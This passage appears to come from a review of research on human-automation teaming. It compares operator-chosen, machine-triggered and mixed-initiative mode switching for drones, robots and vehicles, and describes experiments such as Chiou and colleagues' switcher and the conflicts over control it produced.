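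These results fit the third premise, since operators who agreed with the planner had an easier time and performed better, but they do not show that the agreement came from a shared picture. Participants with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner, and those with negative attitudes to drones in general tended to perform worse. Participants had this experience and these attitudes before they knew anything about the mission.

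The follow-up by Clare, Maere and Cummings suggests that preferences can converge without an exchange of evidence. They let 29 operators set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. The median interval at the end was unchanged in sessions that started at 30 or 45 seconds, and had fallen to 68.5 seconds in sessions that started at 120. The default seems to have shaped what operators wanted, to their disadvantage, since shorter starting intervals led to significantly worse system performance.

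An operator should not always agree with a planner. In the experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues, human guidance improved performance by up to 50 percent on some tasks, though not significantly on those that required fast, precise calculation. Their planner could plan search paths only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Operators could make up for this by sending vehicles to distant areas they thought likely to contain targets. An operator who accepted every search path the planner produced would have lost this benefit.

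### Giving both sides the same goals

Participants in earlier scheduling experiments had complained that the planner's goals differed from their own. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tried to fix this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* by letting operators change the planner's goals. In the drone example, this would be like letting the operator change the machine's loss from 30 to 100.

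Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles on two 20-minute missions. One version of the planner kept its goals fixed, a second let operators prioritize one of five goals, such as tracking targets or saving fuel, and a third let them choose any combination. Operators who could combine goals reclassified unknown targets more accurately than those with fixed goals, and answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could choose only one goal. Mission performance did not differ significantly between the versions.

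In this experiment, a change that helped to align goals seems to have improved the operator's awareness, whereas the argument is that awareness leads to shared preferences. Awareness may have improved because operators who could combine goals had more spare attention and intervened less often to adjust the planner. But the experiment measured awareness and performance, not whether operators and the planner came to prefer the same plans.

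Even establishing an operator's goals can be hard. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and others in which six people planned drone missions, with instructions to focus on the value of the targets and the time taken. By those two criteria, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people adjust the automated planner's goals. Participants confirmed afterwards that they had also applied their own criteria, such as how much risk they would tolerate, so a machine that followed the official instructions exactly would still have used different criteria from theirs.

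Similar thresholds may not produce agreement either. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* found no tendency for people to agree with automation whose response bias matched their own. Response bias is how readily a person or machine reports a signal when the evidence is uncertain. The finding concerns agreement with a machine's judgments, not its modes, but it is a reason not to assume that people will recognise a machine's preferences as similar to theirs and go along with them.

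### Showing operators the robot's condition

In *Robot Health Indicator*, the most direct later test, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) changed what operators knew about the robot and observed which mode they chose. Their software combined signs of trouble, such as rough ground and laser noise, into one estimate of how well the robot could do its job, displayed as a health bar like those in video games. The bar was green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5. Eight people drove a simulated robot with and without the bar while also solving puzzles.

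| Average | With health bar | Without health bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's unhealthy time under manual control | 65% | 45% |
| Completion time | 174 | 175 |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 90% | 95% |

The first difference was statistically significant and supports part of the second premise. When operators could see the machine's estimate of its own condition, their choice of modes shifted in the direction it favoured. But the task took just as long, and accuracy on the puzzles fell significantly, perhaps because the bar was one more thing to watch.

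The test leaves out half of the argument, because the robot had no authority over the mode and no preference to compare with the operator's. The researchers had also told participants that the robot was more likely to fail as the bar turned red, and that they could use the bar to judge when to switch. Participants therefore received a hint about the threshold along with the estimate. The hint worked less well in the middle of the scale. One participant said that red and green clearly showed which mode was better, but that amber was confusing. An amber bar shows a moderate risk but not whether that risk justifies taking over.

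Operators can also revise their picture of a machine by watching it work. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compares search missions run by human-robot teams with missions that robots ran alone. After watching the autonomous runs, one operator said, "I think I might rely on the autonomy a bit more", but added that the robots were probably less efficient than when a person could step in. This operator's picture of the system and preferred mode changed together, though the only evidence is the operator's own account. By contrast, in earlier robot studies that Chiou, Talha and Stolkin review, some participants rejected automatic modes, possibly because they had too little training to understand them.

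Giving people more insight into a robot does not reliably improve results. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) gave people a visual tool for reviewing a simulated search mission they had carried out with robots. Teams that used the tool did not perform significantly better than teams without it. The tool may not have improved their understanding, or they may have needed something other than better understanding.

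In a fuller test of the argument, researchers would ask operators which mode they want, log which mode the machine's rule would select, and compare the two before and after the operator and machine exchange evidence. They would also need to vary the stakes for each side separately from its information. Otherwise, they could mistake a similar threshold for a shared picture, as could happen with the software that Chiou and colleagues tuned on earlier operators.

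## Modes chosen by the operator or by the machine

When an operator and a machine would select different modes, a designer can resolve the conflict by giving one of them the authority to choose. In adaptable automation, only the operator can change the mode. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own mode in response to events, performance or the operator's state. Watchkeeper used both adaptable and adaptive automation.

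In fixed automation, a division of work that suits a quiet period may not suit a busy one. Both approaches address this weakness, but they differ in whether the operator or the machine has to detect that conditions have changed.

### Delegation and Playbook

Miller and Parasuraman's *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) makes the best-known case for letting the operator choose the mode. People already know how to delegate to one another. A manager may ask an experienced assistant for a result but give a new assistant step-by-step instructions, and can change the arrangement from task to task. Miller and Parasuraman want operators to have the same freedom with machines. They therefore treat a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions for particular tasks, rather than a single setting for the whole system.

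To delegate in this way, the operator and the machine must share a model of how each task divides into smaller ones. "Search the harbour", for instance, might consist of flying there, covering the area and reporting any boats. The operator could delegate all three, or choose the search pattern and delegate the rest.

Miller's Playbook interface applies the idea to teams of drones and robots. The name comes from sports, where team members know what to do when the coach calls a rehearsed play. Each play sets a goal and a range of acceptable behaviour, which the operator can narrow, and the software plans within that range. In the harbour search, the operator might sketch the first leg, forbid flight over the ferry terminal, require a pass along the breakwater and rank speed above fuel. That ranking gives the software some information about how the operator weighs speed against fuel, which a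 shared map of the harbour would not provide.

Delegation should also help with mode awareness. An operator who has just called a play knows which one is active and roughly what the vehicles will do, but may miss a change the machine makes on its own.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture an opponent's flag. Teams did better when the operator could use both plays and manual waypoints than when only one was available, although workload rose slightly. The benefit appeared with four robots but disappeared with eight, perhaps because operators no longer had time to decide how to control each robot.

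### Agreeing in advance

The result with eight robots suggests a simple condition. Switching to a better mode is worthwhile when

b × t > k

where b is the benefit per minute of the better mode, t is the number of minutes the operator will use it, and k is the cost of deciding and switching. If the better mode saves 2 units of effort a minute for 3 minutes and switching costs 10, the operator should stay put. In busy periods k rises, because deciding takes attention from other tasks.

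Operators can get around this by deciding before the mission. An operator might agree that a drone will return home if it loses contact for a minute, or that the software will handle routine radio messages once several alarms are active. The machine then switches modes on terms the operator chose when k was low.

Such agreements cover only what the operator foresees, which was the trouble with Master Override at West Wales.

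Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory sides with operator choice in the title of *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022). Her laboratory had built an interface that let a pilot switch between flying a drone by hand and starting a play with a spoken command. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that 19 drone operators found the concept promising after seeing storyboards and a demonstration. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, participants wanted still more flexibility so they could combine several control modes within one task.

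One intermediate mode, nicknamed the "noodle", lets the operator use the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map that sets the drone's path for the near future. Setting a path typically took less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this would take 90 percent less attention than flying the same path by hand. That reduction depends on whether the operator can safely look away while the drone follows the line.

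These ratings and time estimates show that operators like having the choice and can make it quickly. They don't show that operators choose well.

### How operators choose

In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or automatically. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted their own manual control. They also tended to stay in the mode they were already in, and some favoured one mode throughout.

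Either trust or self-confidence can be inaccurate. The novices in Wood's study, for example, might hand a task to a computer that was worse at it than they were.

Operators' trust can also lag behind changes in a mode's reliability. Desai and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Changing Reliability on Trust of Robot Systems*, asked people to guide a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable for part of the run. After the mode recovered, people were slow to return to it. One likely reason is that operators who stop using a mode no longer see how it performs, so they have little evidence that it works again.

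*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 people could choose among as many as six levels of automation in a simulated control task. About 95 percent used one preferred level more than half the time, usually an intermediate one. Most switched rarely, and then only by a small step. Switching rarely may be sensible if neighbouring levels differ little, since b is then small. But a designer who provides six levels so that operators can suit the level to the situation may find that each operator uses only one or two.

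Personality can affect the choice too. In an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, all participants did the same task, but highly extraverted participants chose the highest level of automation, which required a response only to veto the computer's recommendation. Less extraverted participants chose a level at which the computer needed their consent. The correlation between extraversion and the chosen level was very strong.

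Having a choice can even make performance worse. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) found that people performed better at a level of automation the researchers assigned than when they could choose their own. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people controlling uninhabited vehicles decide how much explanation to see with the computer's advice. This did not make their use of the advice more accurate than a fixed setting did.

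Designers can leave operators free to choose a level of automation, prompt them to choose, or require them to. In an experiment with 60 people on a simulated process plant, requiring a choice had only marginal advantages over the other two approaches. Operators moved to higher levels of automation when the room was noisy, which helped offset the effects of the noise, so they can adapt to stress without a machine setting the level for them.

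### What triggers an automatic change

Adaptive automation can help when an operator is too busy to choose a mode. Someone struggling with four drones may not notice that the current mode has stopped working, and a machine can change it without adding to their tasks. In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, Johnson (2025) found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust held up better when events or the operator's state triggered the changes, and when operators could see a change and quickly override it.

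Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) distinguish the ways a system can adapt from the triggers that make it adapt. The trigger is harder to design because it must replace the operator's judgement about when a different mode would be better.

Some systems change mode when a particular event occurs. A combat aircraft might switch on all its defences when the pilot begins a weapon-delivery run. Pilots can learn such a rule beforehand, and designers can match it to existing tactics. But designers have to anticipate the event, and sensors have to detect it. Watchkeeper's software twice misjudged touchdown. An event trigger also works the same way whether the operator is idle or overwhelmed.

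Other systems measure how well the operator is performing. They can help without identifying the problem, but only after performance has begun to suffer. They can also get stuck at high levels of automation. In one drone simulation at Calhoun's laboratory, automation increased more often than it decreased. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the extra automation improved performance, which made the threshold for reducing automation harder to meet. The researchers then made that threshold easier to meet, which kept participants at lower levels.

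When an operator has several tasks, the system also needs a rule for which ones count toward a mode change. Crystal Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, compared a trigger that gave more weight to high-priority tasks with one that treated all tasks equally. Performance did not differ significantly, but participants with the weighted trigger were significantly less surprised by the automation and tended to think its changes matched how they were doing.

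Signals from the body are available even when the operator has nothing to do. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016) used brain activity to trigger automation in a realistic air traffic control task. Ting, Mahfouf and colleagues used heart-rate variability in a simulated process plant in *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state*. These signals vary between people. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites work by Wilson and Russell in which tailoring the automation to the individual had more potential than using group averages. The signals are also as ambiguous for choosing a mode as for estimating situation awareness.

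A model of the operator can predict workload without sensors. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (2021) showed, using a simulated drone fleet, that software could learn to predict changes in workload from recent events and the operator's latest actions. In principle, such a system could help before the workload peaks. But it will misjudge anyone who differs from the people whose data it learned from, and it may mistake an operator who is thinking for one who has little to do.

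Designers can combine triggers to cover some of these gaps. *Implementing adaptive function allocation* supports using both performance and mission events as triggers. In its flight simulation, automatic changes prevented the usual drop in tracking performance when a target first appeared. Pilots also did better at monitoring, which the researchers had not automated. One possible drawback was that tracking became more variable when the pilot and the machine each did part of it.

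Even a correct trigger can lead to the wrong mode change. *Adaptive automation* (2018) tested two responses to drivers who looked away from the road. In one, automated steering took over, and in the other, it switched off so the driver had to steer. Drivers reported the lowest workload when automated steering took over. However, the automated steering never failed in the experiment, so drivers could safely ignore it, which might not be safe on a real road.

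Every automatic change also risks confusing the operator. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* cites Billings and Woods's objection that adaptive systems may be less predictable. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) compare an unwarranted change to a false alarm, which can cancel the benefit of a warning system.

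Changing one task's mode may also impair performance on tasks whose mode has not changed. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which people assigned jobs to drones and then planned the drones' routes. People finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun suspect that people lost track of which level applied to which task. Adjusting each task's level separately, as many adaptive systems would, makes such a mismatch more likely.

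### A trigger based on missed changes

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) report one of the most encouraging results for adaptive automation. Sixteen people each completed twelve five-minute missions supervising a drone and a ground vehicle. They identified targets seen by the drone, dealt with the ground vehicle's stops and answered radio messages. They also pressed a key whenever they noticed an icon had moved on the map.

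In the manual condition, participants did all of this themselves. In the static condition, software began identifying the drone's targets halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software started at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. The table shows results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated for the whole mission.

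| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were much better than none. Adaptive automation was significantly better than static automation for icon moves and workload, but not for the questions.

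The difference between static and adaptive automation is hard to explain, because the two conditions were nearly the same. The software started in all but four of the 64 adaptive missions, and those four had a low task load. Under high load it started for everyone, at the same moment as in the static condition. If tailoring help to the individual had caused the improvement, the advantage should have disappeared under high load, but the researchers found no significant effect of load on the advantage. The improvement may be due to chance or to some other difference in how people experienced the two conditions.

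Four icon moves are also too few to judge a person by. Someone who notices 30 percent of moves in the long run has a 35 percent chance of noticing at least two of the four, and would then get no help. Someone who notices 60 percent has an 18 percent chance of noticing fewer than two, and would then get help they may not need. Using eight moves with the same 50 percent threshold would lower the chance of wrongly withholding help in the first case to 19 percent, but a mission had only eight moves, so it would end before the help could begin.

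### Changing the mode by the clock

Ruff and Calhoun's team tested whether the timing of changes in the level of automation matters. In two earlier experiments with a simulated drone fleet, participants had done better when the level of automation for an image-analysis task changed with their performance than when it stayed fixed. The team wondered whether any change of level would have helped, just by making people pay attention.

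*Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 24 people divided into two groups. In one group, the level of automation changed with performance. In the other, it changed after set amounts of time, at a rate taken from an earlier experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

This weakens the earlier evidence. An adaptive system may outperform a fixed level of automation without detecting when the operator needs help, in which case a timer would be cheaper and easier to predict. Because a fixed level is too easy a comparison, researchers need to compare the adaptive system with one that changes level just as often for reasons unrelated to the operator.

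The experiment doesn't prove that a timer is just as good, because with about 12 people in each group it could reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly 1.2 standard deviations. The level also changed significantly more often in the performance group, so the disruption of extra changes might have offset any benefit from better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design, in which each person in the timed group gets exactly the changes that a partner in the performance group received. The partners would then differ only in whether the changes matched their own performance.

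### Operator choice against machine choice

Most research compares adaptive automation with manual control or a fixed level of automation. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, quote an earlier review that found substantial evidence from such comparisons for adaptive automation but much less for adaptable automation. Only a few experiments have compared the two directly.

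| Experiment | Performance | Workload | Operators' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidwell and colleagues, simulated drones | Operators noticed more changes when they chose; image analysis was slightly faster when the machine chose | Higher when operators chose | More confident when they chose |
| Sauer, Kao and Wastell, simulated process plant | No clear difference | Highest when performance triggered the changes | More confident when they chose |
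| Melman and colleagues, simulated driving | Better in curves when the machine chose | Less effort in curves when the machine chose | 11 preferred the machine's choice and 13 their own |

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) used the same drone simulation as Ruff and Calhoun. In some trials, the system set the level of automation for image analysis based on the participant's performance. In others, the same participant could change the level at any time. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level helped keep people involved and alert to unexpected changes. The extra work may also have slowed their image analysis. The differences in alertness and speed were both small.

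Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) divided 36 people into three groups. Operators chose the level of automation in the first group, events triggered changes in the second, and the operator's performance triggered them in the third. After three hours of training, each person worked for four hours, partly in noise. Operators who chose the level managed the plant more actively. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported the highest fatigue, anxiety and workload. Melman and colleagues note that the performance trigger may have been too insensitive to change the level often. The result therefore counts against that trigger more than against adaptive automation in general.

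Melman and colleagues tested automatic switching under more favorable conditions. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook traffic, drove straight and then took a series of curves. The steering could be slow, which suits a straight road, or fast, which suits curves. In one condition, the car switched between the two at fixed places. In another, the driver switched with a button, and an arrow on the dashboard suggested a change at those same places.

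In curves, drivers stayed in lane better and reported less effort when the car switched steering modes for them. When drivers switched modes with a button, one took all the curves with slow steering, and others spent effort deciding when to press it. About five were late to return to slow steering after overtaking. But about ten switched to fast steering before the arrow appeared, so they had anticipated the curves without help. Drivers switched 5.5 times on average, while the car always switched three times.

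Drivers' preferences did not follow their performance. Twelve drivers ranked the automatic version first among four steering systems, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Only four ranked the button version that low. Drivers who disliked fast steering could avoid it with the button, but not when the car switched by itself. The car also changed its steering while drivers were still overtaking, and Melman and colleagues think this unpredictability may explain why the automatic version saved no effort during that maneuver.

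Recent work has moved towards machines that learn when to switch. *LAMS* (2025) uses a large language model to change the control mode of an assistive robot, and adjusts its rules as the user repeats a task. Ten people compared it with three other ways of switching. The researchers looked at how often participants had to switch manually and which method participants preferred. They did not analyse completion times, which they thought depended mainly on familiarity and attention. A test like this can show that a system reduces manual switching, but not that it helps people do the job better.

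### Time, reliability and training

No approach was best on every measure in these experiments. Operators were more confident when they chose the mode themselves, but letting the machine choose could save effort if the trigger was good.

Time pressure is a reason to let the machine choose the mode, because an operator who needs several seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do may act too late. It also makes an unexpected mode change more dangerous, since the operator has less time to work out what happened. An automatic change is safest when the operator can anticipate it, as with steering that switches mode 100 metres before a curve.

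The trigger has to pick the right moment, and the mode it selects has to be reliable. Picking the moment was easy for Melman and colleagues because they had designed the road and knew where the curves were. A system that infers an operator's needs from four icon moves or a heartbeat will be wrong more often. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) found that when automation missed a conflict, people took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it if they had been using a higher degree of automation. A machine that responds to overload by raising the degree of automation therefore leaves a busy operator less ready for its mistakes. If the automation becomes unreliable, an operator may be better placed than the machine to abandon it, but could be slow to return to it after it recovers.

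Training might help operators choose better, but it is less clear that it changes their habits. In an experiment with 40 people on a simulated process plant, some trained for three hours with a system that was always right and others with one that was right half the time. The difference had little effect on how well they performed later, and most rarely switched levels either way. Three hours is short compared with a pilot's or plant operator's training, and the drivers in Melman and colleagues' study practised with each system for only two minutes. Experienced operators may know their own limits better, but may also have stronger habits.

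For now, operator choice is the safer default when there is time to decide and the trigger for an automatic change is unproven. Automatic changes make most sense for predictable events that leave no time for a decision. Many systems have to handle both situations. Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, argue from operational experience that neither approach is enough by itself, and propose that the operator and the system select the mode together.

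## Modes that either the operator or the machine can change

An operator and a machine can select the mode together through mixed-initiative control, in which either may change it. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, count control over part of a mission as mixed only if each member of the team has the authority to take that control from the other.

Many systems labeled mixed-initiative do not let both the operator and the machine take the initiative. In a planning system for the Mars Exploration Rovers, only the user could start a planning operation. Jiang and Arkin also exclude a vehicle scheduler by Clare and colleagues, because operators could adjust the planner's goals but the planner had no comparable power over the operators.

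When both the operator and the machine can change the mode, they need a way to hand over control. Most of the mixed-initiative systems that Jiang and Arkin surveyed had no way to do this and simply took control. Handovers are a weak point in human teams too. Jiang and Arkin cite a patient in Florida who had the wrong leg amputated after staff miscommunicated during a handover. People who work well together sometimes hand over without speaking, but according to Jiang and Arkin this works only if they share an accurate picture of the task and of what each will do.

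### A switcher that compares two speeds

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a mixed-initiative system for a robot with the same two modes as in the rescue-robot experiment above: teleoperation, in which the operator drives the robot with a joypad, and autonomy, in which the robot drives itself to a destination the operator clicks on. Either the operator, by pressing a button, or a program called the switcher can change the mode.

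The switcher repeats four steps:

1. A planner finds the shortest route to the destination on a stored map and calculates how fast the robot should now be moving along it.
2. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed. The difference is the error, e(t).
3. It smooths the error to filter out brief disturbances.
4. If the smoothed error is too large, it changes the mode, whoever is driving.

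The planner leaves out obstacles that are missing from the stored map, so its ideal speed is optimistic. The smoothing formula is

E(t) = 0.06 e(t) + 0.94 E(t−1)

where E(t) is the smoothed error after update t. Each new measurement therefore counts for 6 percent of the total, and older ones gradually fade.

In the first version, the switcher acted when E passed 0.07 metres per second. Suppose that the operator puts down the joypad and the robot stops. The error is then 0.1 m/s, the largest possible value, because the planner never asks for a bigger change of speed than the robot can make at once. If E starts at zero, this constant error gives

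E(t) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ᵗ)

which is 0.0691 after 19 updates and 0.0710 after 20. The switcher therefore acts at the 20th update. A stop lasting only five updates would raise E to about 0.027 and have no effect.

Chiou and colleagues set the values 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying recordings of people who had driven the robot and chosen its modes themselves. They tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that produced switches closest in time to the operators' own, penalising each switch that no operator had made at about that moment.

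Even so, the threshold version changed the mode so often in a pilot test that Chiou and colleagues called it intrusive and impractical. One weakness of any such threshold is that speed alone does not show why a robot is making no progress. An operator who is backing out of a corner and one who has stopped paying attention both produce a large error, but only the second needs help.

The second version uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to more than one category. An error of 0.07 m/s, for example, is partly "medium" and partly "large". The switcher keeps the current mode if the error is small or medium, and changes it if the error is large, unless the robot is reversing.

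This change makes little difference for a robot that is not reversing. On the published curves, "large" outweighs "medium" above about 0.074 m/s, so the fuzzy version would act on the stopped robot at the 22nd update instead of the 20th. The exemption for reversing was probably more important, because it gives the switcher a crude way to detect that the operator is mid-manoeuvre.

### The simulated robot

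Chiou and colleagues first tested the fuzzy version with 16 people, who drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. As in the rescue-robot experiment, the researchers hampered each mode in turn, with laser noise in one area and ten puzzles in another. Whenever the switcher changed the mode, the participant heard an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure alarm, then a synthetic voice announcing the new mode.

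Participants made one trip with mixed-initiative control and one in which only the machine could change the mode. The researchers compared these trips with earlier ones in which the same people had done all the switching.

| Average | Operator switching | Mixed-initiative | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 |
| Time for a set of puzzles (seconds) | 40.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
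| Mode changes | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |

Both arrangements with the switcher were significantly faster than operator switching. But the operator-switching trips took place seven months earlier, in the same arena and with the same kind of puzzle. Everyone therefore had more practice by the time they used the switcher, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

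The number of mode changes is another reason for doubt. On the mixed-initiative trips, the switcher made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes, and for four of the 16 participants it made none. So few interventions seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds. The switcher may have helped just by being there, since participants could turn to the puzzles knowing that it would step in. One said that if they neglected the robot completely, "at least it will do something meaningful".

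The seven-month gap doesn't affect the comparison between mixed-initiative and machine-only control, because people made those trips in the same experiment and in varied order. They were 18 seconds faster when they could also change the mode themselves, although they found it slightly more work. Human judgement seems to have helped, even though people switched more than necessary; the machine made only about three changes. Much of the human switching looks like habit, because people who switched often when they alone had control also tended to switch often in mixed-initiative control (r = 0.85).

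The later experiment that produced the 2021 questionnaire results avoided the gap. In their analysis of learning, Chiou and colleagues found that the operator-switching and mixed-initiative groups in that experiment performed equally well at driving. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the large advantage found in the first experiment.

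### The real robot

In Chiou and colleagues' second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot along a corridor in a university building and into a series of search areas. Each area contained a hazard sign and a "victim", represented by a toy meerkat if alive or a teddy bear if dead. After leaving an area, participants had to mark on a paper floor plan what they had seen. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

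| Average | Teleoperation only | Operator switching | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Mode changes | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |

Operator switching was significantly faster than teleoperation. Mixed-initiative control fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either. It no longer had the advantage it had shown in simulation, and participants now changed modes significantly more often under mixed-initiative control than when they did all the switching themselves.

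The extra changes came from both the switcher and the operator. The switcher made 3.4 of the 15.1 changes and the operator made the other 11.7, about 2.6 more than under operator switching. Operators would have made roughly that many more changes if they had reversed most of the switcher's decisions.

Trips on which the switcher acted more often also took longer (r = 0.68). The researchers note that the switcher may have slowed people down, or may have acted more often for people who were already struggling, and the correlation does not show which is correct. Participants' comments fit the first explanation better. Many said they generally trusted the switcher but that it was sometimes intrusive and kept them from driving freely. Some thought it was unnecessary because they could easily change the mode themselves.

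### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues call the problem conflict for control. Suppose an operator has set the centre of an office as the destination but then drives towards a hazard sign to read it. The robot stops making progress towards the centre, so the error grows and the switcher changes to autonomy. The robot turns away from the sign. The operator, who has not finished, switches back to teleoperation and drives towards the sign again, and the error starts to grow again.

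To guard against rapid reversals, the switcher restarted its average after every mode change and could not act for a couple of seconds. This did not help an operator who needed longer than that to read a sign. A longer pause would have given the operator more time, but it would also have left a neglected robot standing still for longer.

Of the six models that Saget and colleagues describe, the faulty one was the machine's model of the operator. It contained a single goal, the destination on the map, and nothing updated that goal when the operator's intention changed. The conflict could have arisen even if the operator and the switcher agreed on the robot's position and speed, so better sensors or a more accurate map would not have resolved it.

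The box in the doorway was different because the planner's model of the situation was wrong. It treated the doorway as clear, so its ideal speed was too high for anyone. An operator edging past the box produced a large error, but the robot's own navigation also had trouble with the narrow gap. The switcher was designed on the assumption that whoever received control could correct the problem, so it could take control from an operator who was doing as well as possible and give it to software that would do no better.

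### Giving the machine a model of the operator

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, tried to supply the missing model. Their new switcher uses a webcam to measure the angle of the operator's head, and estimates from this whether the operator is attending to the screen. It also estimates the operator's goal by assigning each possible destination a probability based on the robot's distance to it and the direction the robot is pointing.

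The switcher applies the new rules first. If the operator is looking away, it keeps the robot in autonomy, or switches it to autonomy if it is moving under teleoperation. If the operator seems to be exploring, the switcher leaves the operator in control, however large the error. If none of these rules applies, it decides by comparing speeds.

Thirteen people used both switchers in a simulated disaster site where they had to explore two areas.

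| Average per trip | Old switcher | New switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by researchers | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Mode changes by the switcher | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| All mode changes | 28.15 | 16.38 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but completion time and workload hardly changed. The fall in collisions matters most for a real robot. Eight people hit something with the old switcher, often while fighting for control in a confined space, compared with three using the new one.

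The conflict counts are partly subjective because the researchers recorded a conflict whenever they believed one had occurred. But the participants' reports agree closely with these counts, and the mode changes and collisions do not depend on anyone's impression. These results are better evidence than the questionnaire study offers that a fuller picture of the operator leads to fewer disputes over the mode.

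The method did not end the disputes, and about four or five remained on each trip. It also relies on knowing the places an operator might want to visit, so an operator who stops to examine something unexpected could still look like one who is driving badly.

A simpler way to learn the goal is to have the operator state it. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, including Chiou and Stolkin, 2025) describes a system for dismantling electric-car batteries in which the operator types what to remove. Language models turn the request into a sequence of steps for two robot arms, and the operator can edit the sequence or take control at any time. The study tested the quality of the plans and the effort of using the interface, but not whether stating a goal prevents conflicts over the mode. A typed goal can also go out of date,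 as the click on the map did.

Operators may also need to know what the machine plans to do. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) tested a system that conveys the robot's plans to the operator. Ten participants preferred it, and the two alternatives were each preferred by one participant. The system used shared control, in which the software adjusts the operator's commands instead of changing the mode, so the operator had no mode changes to dispute.

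### Asking before taking control

The machine could also propose a change instead of making it. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a scheme by Owan and others for robots in confined spaces, in which either side can propose a transfer of control, but the other must consent. An operator reading a hazard sign could then refuse and carry on.

One of the main reasons for letting a machine change modes is that it can act when the operator cannot, for example after the operator loses communication with the robot. Requiring the operator's consent removes this advantage. Jiang and Arkin mention a compromise by Bruemmer and colleagues, in which the robot announces that it is taking control and the human can veto the change. Because this design treats silence as consent, it has the same weakness as the Patriot crews' veto.

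Another design, by Adams and colleagues, resolves every conflict in the human's favour, which stops control from passing endlessly back and forth. But the design also lets the robot take over when its sensors detect extreme stress or panic in the human. A panicking operator who resisted would win the conflict, so the rule could block the takeover in the situation the takeover was meant for.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, put costs on these choices. In their model, the machine can take control from the human only if both agree. The human can take control from the machine by agreement or by overriding it. Suppose that the machine is in control and that human control would save an expected amount S. An attempt to override is worthwhile when

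p × S > h

where h is the cost to the human of taking over and p is the probability that the human actually intervenes. A handover by agreement always succeeds, but it adds the machine's cost of asking, a. It is worthwhile when

S > h + a

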